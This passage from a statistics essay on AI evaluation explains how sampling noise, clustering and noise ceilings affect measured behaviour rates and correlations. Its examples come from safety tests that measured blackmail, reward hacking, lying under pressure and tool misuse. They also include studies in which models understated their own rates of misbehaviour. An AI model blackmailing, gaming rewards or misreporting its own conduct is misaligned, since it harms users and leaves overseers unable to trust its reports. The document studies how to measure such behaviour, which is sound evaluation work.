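| 50 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 0.059 |

Another 900 resamples of a single wording barely reduce the error, because R appears only in the last term. An evaluator who looked only at the resamples would report a standard error of 0.015, about a seventh of the real one. Spreading the original 100 responses over ten wordings reduces the error far more.

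Messing found the same diminishing returns on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the three graders' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Moving from one wording and one grader to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only about 5% more. These shares are for the average over 141 items, and Messing notes that the noise between repeats was large for individual items.

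The best balance also depends on what a new wording costs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives the optimal number of responses per problem as

R = √[(average noise / variance of true rates) × (cost of a new problem / cost of a response)].

On its coding benchmark, the first ratio is about 0.28, so repeating a problem is worthwhile only when adding a new one takes more effort than collecting about 3.5 responses. Unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. In the running example, the ratio is 24. If writing and checking a new wording takes as much effort as collecting ten responses, the best number is about 15 responses per wording. With the same relative effort, the best number on the benchmark is about two responses per problem.

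A pilot can estimate these variances only if it has at least two responses per wording, and it may need many more. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin counted the brands that models named. With five responses each, the reliability was 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts. Taken at face value, 0.27 implies that each version needs about 54 responses to reach 0.8. But the 95% interval ran from 0.00 to 0.52, so the pilot was too small to settle the number. (These figures replace earlier ones that Żatuchin withdrew because they came from synthetic data.)

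### Why 500 responses may not be 500 observations

Five responses to each of 100 prompts give 500 outcomes, but responses to the same prompt share its true rate. If ρ is the intraclass correlation and m the number of responses per prompt, the average over P prompts has the variance

[μ(1 − μ)/(Pm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. With ρ = 0.5, typical of the benchmark questions discussed earlier, it equals 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 500 responses then give about as much precision as 167 responses to 167 different prompts. If the average rate is 0.30, the 95% interval is ±7 points instead of ±4. With ρ = 0.04, as in the running example, the design effect is only 1.16.

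This correction applies to claims about prompts in general. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* calculated intervals as if all its runs were independent. For new problems, these intervals were about half the correct width. For the 99 problems tested, they were about twice the correct width because they counted fixed differences in difficulty as random error. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs of models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

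Prompts can form clusters too. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that safety benchmarks often contain many prompts built from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones.

Kaur also distinguishes the rate per prompt, which is the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response, from the rate per response. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 2% of the time on every prompt. With five responses per prompt, the rate per prompt will be about 9.6%. If the model always responds harmfully to 2% of prompts and never to the others, both rates are 2%. The rate per prompt shows how widespread the problem is but depends on the number of samples, while users experience the rate per response.

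Her example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts, and the 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

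### "On this prompt" and "in general"

The noise floor from resampling a single prompt is enough to support a claim about what a model does on that prompt, provided the grader is accurate and the claim is limited to the version tested. If deleting a sentence lowers the rate of blackmail from 50 in 100 responses to 20 in 100, the difference is almost five standard errors, so the sentence clearly matters in that prompt. Such a narrow finding can be important by itself, since one ordinary prompt that reliably leads to blackmail is already a problem.

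Testing whether such sentences tend to cause blackmail requires other scenarios and wordings, and each scenario then counts as roughly one observation. Suppose an evaluator deletes such a sentence from each of ten scenarios, and the measured reductions in blackmail average 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 across scenarios. The 95% interval for the average reduction runs from about −1 to 21 points. If the effect really varies that much between scenarios, resampling the same prompts would not narrow the interval.

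*New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction for benchmarks. It notes that two models can differ significantly in accuracy on a benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

Collecting more data of the same kind can make a general claim less trustworthy. Messing simulated confidence intervals for comparisons between chatbots, using one grader and one wording, and checked how often they contained the average over three graders and five wordings. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 the nominal 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result for that one grader and wording.

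## Deciding whether a low correlation is a real failure

A correlation of 0.25 between predicted and measured rates can come from an excellent predictor or a poor one, depending on how noisy the measured rates are. To find out which, an evaluator has to estimate what the correlation would have been without sampling noise, and how uncertain that estimate is.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

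Noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities. Dividing by the same quantity reverses this:

estimated true correlation = observed correlation / √(R of predictions × R of measured rates).

Statisticians call this step disattenuation. If the predictor gives one fixed number per unit, the reliability of the predictions is 1, so the evaluator divides the observed correlation only by the noise ceiling.

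Suppose the observed correlation is 0.25. If the ceiling is 0.30, the estimate is 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, so the predictor may be nearly perfect. If the ceiling is 0.90, the estimate is 0.25/0.90 = 0.28, and the predictor has missed most of what it could have predicted. Both ceilings are realistic. A ceiling of 0.30 arises with ten responses per unit when the true rates are close to 0.5 and have a standard deviation of only 0.05. The running example has a ceiling of 0.90 with 100 responses per unit.

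The observed correlation is uncertain, and dividing it by the ceiling magnifies that uncertainty. With 100 units, the 95% interval around 0.25 runs from 0.06 to 0.43. Dividing both ends by a ceiling of 0.90 gives 0.06 to 0.47, which rules out a strong predictor. Dividing them by 0.30 gives 0.19 to more than 1, so the predictor could be anything from weak to perfect. With ten units and a ceiling of 0.90, the corrected interval runs from −0.50 to 0.84, which doesn't rule out a strong predictor. The corrected intervals treat the ceiling as known, so the real uncertainty is greater.

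### Four outcomes

The verdict depends on what would count as success, which the evaluator should decide before seeing the result. If a useful predictor needs a true correlation of at least 0.5, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What the estimates look like | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Noise explains the low correlation | The corrected interval lies above 0.5 | Draw more responses per unit and confirm that the correlation rises |
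| The failure is real | The corrected interval lies below 0.5 | Try another predictor or another way of asking; more responses won't help |
| The true rates barely differ | The data rule out differences large enough to matter | Choose units that differ more, or score the predicted level instead of the ranking |
| The data cannot tell | The corrected interval includes 0.5, or the reliability could be almost anything | Add units, responses or both |

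The last two outcomes are easy to confuse because both can produce an estimated reliability of zero. They differ in how much true variation the data can exclude. Suppose the measured rates average 0.5 and vary exactly as much as expected from sampling noise alone. With 30 units and 100 responses per unit, this rules out a standard deviation of the true rates above about 0.04, so the units are alike. With ten units and ten responses per unit, a standard deviation of 0.2 is still possible, so the data show almost nothing about whether the units differ.

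When the data don't show whether a low correlation is a real failure, adding units usually helps more than adding responses. In the running example, a corrected correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.42 when 1,000 responses are spread over ten units, and about 0.19 when they are spread over 100, even though each rate is then much noisier. But a single prompt may have only ten sentences to delete. More responses will then make each rate more precise, but the correlation for that prompt will remain uncertain, and the evaluator will need more prompts to reach a firm conclusion.

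### Reliabilities close to zero

The correction becomes unstable when an estimated reliability is close to zero. An estimate of 0.0001 multiplies the correlation by 100, and a negative estimate has no real square root. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, ran into both problems with two scores for how hard an image is for a neural network to learn. Their images came from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes and about 500 training images per class. They averaged each score over two training runs, correlated the two scores within each class and applied the standard correction. The result was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the most extreme value was about 24,000.

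Estimating the reliabilities from separate data does not solve this. Li and Ni proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, the correction's mean squared error is infinite even among experiments where both estimated reliabilities are positive. Estimates just above zero may be rare, but they produce corrected values large enough to make the average squared error infinite. In practice, this matters less as the number of units or the reliability grows, because estimates near zero become extremely unlikely.

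Li and Ni recommend a more cautious procedure:

1. Test whether each reliability is above zero, using an F-test at the 10% level.
2. If either test fails, leave the correlation uncorrected and label it as such.
3. If both pass, calculate an upper 90% confidence bound for each reliability, divide by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and limit the result to the range from −1 to 1.

The F-test compares the mean square between units with the mean square within them. For the ten counts in the earlier binomial example, the mean squares were 0.333 and 0.244, a ratio of 1.36. The threshold for ten units with ten responses each is about 1.70, so the procedure would not apply the correction. Experiments of that size on the running example would pass the test only about 30% of the time. The pass rate rises to about 85% with 100 units, and to about 97% with ten units and 100 responses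 each.

Li and Ni tested the procedure on simulated data with a known true correlation. With 50 units and a reliability of 0.2 for both measures, it left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time, and its mean squared error was 0.12, the same as with no correction. The standard correction, limited to the range −1 to 1, had an error of 0.52. With 500 units, the procedure usually corrected the correlation, and its error fell to 0.048, compared with 0.105 for the uncorrected correlation.

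Leaving a correlation uncorrected avoids absurd values, but the result can still be far from the truth. When the true correlation in the 50-unit simulation was 0.8, noise reduced the expected observed correlation to about 0.16, and the procedure's typical error was about 0.65. An evaluator who reads that 0.16 as a failure makes the mistake the correction was meant to prevent. Li and Ni suggest reporting an interval for the true correlation, but at a reliability of 0.2 their intervals averaged 1.9 in width, nearly the whole range from −1 to 1.

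The upper bounds also protect only against overstating a predictor's success, because a higher reliability means a smaller correction. To show that a predictor failed, the evaluator should use the lower bound instead, which gives a larger correction. For example, 100 units like those in the running example, with ten responses each and an estimated reliability of 0.29, have 90% bounds of about 0.15 and 0.43. An observed correlation of 0.25 then becomes 0.38 with the upper bound and 0.64 with the lower one. The 0.38 is a deliberately cautious estimate of the predictor's success, so it is not enough on its own to show that the predictor failed.

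The bounds assume normally distributed noise of equal size in every unit, which measured rates do not have. Li and Ni therefore check whether a unit's variance rises or falls with its average. If the rank correlation between variance and average is stronger than 0.5, they calculate a second bound by resampling the units and use the larger bound. Rare behaviours will always need this second bound, because the variance depends on m(1 − m), where m is the measured rate, and this increases with m as long as every measured rate is below 0.5.

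### Estimates above 1 and shared errors

A corrected correlation can exceed 1 by chance, without any mistake. A perfect predictor's observed correlation is above the ceiling about half the time, and dividing it by the ceiling then gives more than 1. But if the average over many contexts is well above 1, there is probably a mistake. The evaluator may have used the reliability for too few responses, or the predictions may share errors with the measured rates.

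Shared errors are the more serious problem, because the correction magnifies them. In Li and Ni's image data, the errors of two scores from the same training run correlated at 0.28. In their simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15. They avoided this by taking the two scores from different training runs. Over all 50,000 training images, the observed correlation was 0.64, and their method corrected it to 0.88. The standard correction gave between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on how they assigned the runs.

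Predictions share errors with the measured rates whenever the predictor has access to the responses used to score it. Suppose a forecaster reads five of the ten responses for each unit and reports the rate it sees. Its predictions would correlate with the ten-response rates at 0.71 even if every unit had the same true rate. Scoring the forecaster only on responses it has not seen avoids this problem.

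### Agreement between models on fragile tasks

Li and colleagues applied the correction where reliabilities were uncertain and errors could be shared. They put 3 to 20 questions in one prompt and compared whether the same questions lost accuracy in different models, and in the same model when the number of questions per prompt changed.

The two independent passes described earlier, which kept baseline errors from being shared, also supplied the reliabilities. The correlation between the losses in the first and second passes gave the reliability of a single pass. Each set of losses came from a single pass, so this reliability could be used directly, without the Spearman–Brown formula.

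| Losses compared | Corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same number of questions | 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, trained by the same method | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Same model, different numbers of questions | 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.85 |

The size of the correction depends on the reliabilities. If these were 0.5, the correlations in the first and last rows would have been 0.12 and about 0.41 before correction. Noise would have halved both, so it cannot explain why one is more than three times the other. The low agreement between models is therefore real, and a list of fragile questions for one model is little help in predicting which questions are fragile for most other models.

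Li and colleagues did not cut off estimates at 1, which is sensible when averaging because removing only the values that are too high would bias the average downwards. In a smaller comparison of three training stages of one model, the corrected correlation between the first two stages was 1.03, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.38, so the data are compatible with complete agreement or with a correlation of 0.7. The final stage correlated with the first at 0.69, but that interval runs from 0.46 to 0.92, so the evidence that the last stage has different weak points is thin.

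### Why noise does not rescue self-report

Blandfort and Pawar provide the clearest example of a real failure. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, exam accuracy, giving in to user pushback, reward hacking (choosing answers for points), breaking an airline's rules, transferring customers to human staff, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. In the simplest test, they described a situation to a model and asked how often it would show the behaviour. In the most generous test, they showed the model the exact items on which they had measured the behaviour.

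As a comparison, they predicted each model's rates from the average rates of the other models, without asking the model anything. The table gives average correlations for five evaluations and for all nine:

| Evaluation | Self-report | Prediction from exact items | Other models' average behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Giving in to pushback | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
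| Reward hacking | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Breaking airline rules | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| All nine | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Median share of the noise ceiling, all nine | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

The last column shows that noise is not the main explanation for the low correlations. Predictions from other models' behaviour reach 0.53 on the same measured rates, and no predictor can be expected to beat the ceiling, so the average ceiling is unlikely to be much below 0.53. Dividing by 0.53 would raise the correlation for self-report only from 0.04 to 0.08, and for prediction from the exact items only from 0.24 to 0.45. This argument does not rely on the simulated ceilings, which may be too high if Blandfort and Pawar simulated them from raw rates.

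Two further results suggest that the low correlation is a real failure. Self-reports averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and 42 points below for misuse of tools. Sampling errors average zero, so they cannot cause a consistent understatement. The models also gave consistent answers when Blandfort and Pawar asked repeatedly, so noise in the predictions is not responsible for the low correlation either.

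The low correlation is partly due to how the question was asked. When asked directly about pushback and misuse of tools, models denied the behaviour almost every time, and Blandfort and Pawar scored a constant prediction as zero because it does not rank the test items. When the researchers instead asked which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, the average correlation rose to 0.22, although the models had no extra information about the test items. So the models had some relevant knowledge that the direct question did not bring out.

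Little of that knowledge was about the model itself. Questions about what capable AI agents in general would do with the exact items gave a correlation of 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.24 for questions about the model. A model's answers also correlated with other models' behaviour (0.25) nearly as strongly as with its own (0.27). Noise in the measured rates lowers both of those correlations, so it is unlikely to hide a large advantage for self-prediction.

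The verdict is weaker for the airline test, which cannot show on its own whether self-report fails. It had only seven conditions, with eight conversations per task, and even the behaviour of other models did not predict the rates. With seven conditions, a correlation of zero has a 95% interval from −0.75 to 0.75. The ceilings are little help here, because a reliability of 0.5 simulated from raw rates with eight samples corresponds to a true reliability of about zero.

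### What the dropped cases leave open

Blandfort and Pawar dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation before calculating these averages. In nine of the 15, the model did not show the behaviour in any test condition, and eight of those nine involved the study's frontier models. A self-report of "never" would have been accurate on the available data, but a correlation cannot measure that accuracy because there is no ranking to predict. Testing whether the safest models describe their own safety correctly requires a score that compares the reported rate with the measured one, such as the average absolute error.

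The rates in the other six combinations varied but were too noisy. Five of these combinations came from the test of demographic bias, which compares approval rates for different applicants. With 50 responses for each side of a comparison and approval rates near 0.5, the difference has a standard error of about 0.10. The measured differences in the dropped combinations had standard deviations of only 0.11 to 0.19.

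The published average for demographic bias covers only seven of the twelve models and settings. This gap matters because models differed more on demographic bias than on most other evaluations, which made any self-knowledge easier to detect. Collecting four times as many responses would halve the standard error and probably restore some of the missing cases.

Dropping these cases was still reasonable. The filter used only the measured rates, so it could not favour one prediction method over another, and including the noisy cases would have pulled every method's average towards zero.

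### Deleted segments within one prompt

*Strangers to Themselves* compares conditions with different prompts. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* is closer to the single-context problem because it compares segments within a prompt, such as one piece of evidence or one logical rule. The researchers trained a copy of the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think to read one of the model's solutions and predict how much deleting each segment would change the answer.

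The trained forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured effects. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which read the same solutions without special training, reached 0.69 and 0.67. The paper gives no noise ceiling and no reliability for the measured effects, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap between these correlations and 1 is forecast error and how much is noise in the measured effects.

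Each target could be quite noisy. The researchers ran the full prompt and each edited version ten times, and if the original answer became more frequent after an edit, they recorded an effect of zero. Suppose the model gives its usual answer 80% of the time and a segment has no influence. Among prompts that pass the study's 70% consistency filter, the measured effect of deleting that segment would average 0.09, and it would be 0.2 or more about 22% of the time. Many segments with no influence would then receive different positive scores, and no forecaster could predict their order.

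The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was much higher, at 0.93, so the ceiling for that measure must be at least about that high. This pattern would arise if a few segments changed the answer almost completely while most had no effect, because large effects dominate a Pearson correlation, whereas a rank correlation gives just as much weight to the order of the segments that have no effect.

These figures pool 16,320 segments from 281 prompts, and one dataset of logic puzzles supplies 72% of the segments. They do not show how well the forecaster ranks the segments within a typical prompt, and the ceiling for that comparison could vary widely. For a prompt with 14 segments and ten runs per deletion, the ceiling is 0.94 if three deletions lower the rate of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.2 and the rest have no effect. It falls to 0.49 if the 14 rates instead average 0.8 with a standard deviation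 of 0.07. One could estimate these ceilings from the existing runs by splitting the ten runs for each edited prompt in half, calculating the effects without cutting them off at zero, and correlating the two halves within each original prompt.

Even without a ceiling, the study supports comparisons between forecasters, because noise in the targets affects all of them. In a second task, the forecasters predicted how often the model would repeat its answer to the same prompt. On the logic puzzles, the trained forecaster had a rank correlation of 0.63 and Claude had 0.07. Noise cannot explain Claude's result, because the trained forecaster did far better on the same targets. But Claude's ordinary correlation was 0.69, which suggests that it recognised the most unstable prompts but could not rank the others.

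On a set of mathematical word problems, the trained forecaster reached a rank correlation of only 0.14 in the same task, and Claude and GPT-5.4 were close to zero. Because no method did well by rank, these results don't show that a higher rank correlation was possible. The forecaster's ordinary correlation of 0.46 means the targets contain some signal, but without a reliability estimate we can't tell whether 0.14 is a poor result or close to the best available.

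### Repeating the comparison with completion probabilities

When the model answers in one step and the evaluator can read its token probabilities, the evaluator can test for sampling noise more directly than any correction allows. The evaluator keeps the same predictions and units, replaces each measured rate with the probability of the relevant completion, and recalculates the correlation. If the correlation stays low, sampling noise in the rates was not the cause.

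Suppose the original correlation in the running example was 0.25 with ten responses per unit. Disattenuation divides this by the estimated ceiling of 0.54, which gives 0.46. If the correlation with exact probabilities is near 0.46, sampling noise lowered the original correlation by about as much as the correction implied. If it is 0.20, the predictor is weak on these units, and the original 0.25 was partly luck. If it is 0.90, the original correlation was unluckily low or the estimated ceiling was too high.

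The test can mislead if the completions don't capture the behaviour. If their log-odds correlate with the true rates at 0.70, even a perfect predictor of those rates will reach only 0.70, and that figure replaces the noise ceiling. A low correlation could then come from the completions or the predictor, so the evaluator has to check the log-odds against sampled responses before concluding that the predictor failed. A small number of units is still a problem when the probabilities are exact. With ten units, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a strong predictor.

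Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to check an effect instead of a correlation. They read the probability of the correct option directly and found that irrelevant text still changed it. The segment-deletion study could not use the test in this simple form because its models write long reasoning before answering. Reading the answer's probability after each sampled piece of reasoning would remove only part of the noise.

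### Can a noise ceiling excuse any bad result?

A sceptic may object that the correction lets researchers explain away any failure, because a researcher whose predictor scores 0.10 can always claim that the ceiling was 0.12.

A researcher can test whether noise explains a low correlation by collecting more responses per unit. If it does, the correlation must rise by the amount that the reliability formula predicts. In the running example, an observed correlation of 0.25 with ten responses per unit should become about 0.41 with 100. With 300 units, the 95% interval around 0.41 would run from 0.31 to 0.50, so a correlation that stayed at 0.25 would be clear evidence against the noise explanation.

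A low ceiling is also no evidence that a predictor works. If a predictor scores 0.10 against a ceiling of 0.12, the experiment could hardly have distinguished it from a useless one. The result doesn't show that the predictor is bad, but the researcher cannot divide 0.10 by 0.12 and claim a true correlation of 0.83. If the true correlation is zero, dividing by the ceiling still gives zero on average, however low the ceiling is.

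The objection is valid when researchers choose the ceiling after seeing the scores. They can pick the estimator that gives the lowest value, or drop the contexts in which their method did badly and call them noisy. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the estimator and the cut-off in advance, calculating both from the measured rates alone, and applying them to every predictor. If they also publish the uncorrected correlation, the ceiling with its interval, and the list of dropped contexts, readers can repeat the calculation with less generous assumptions.
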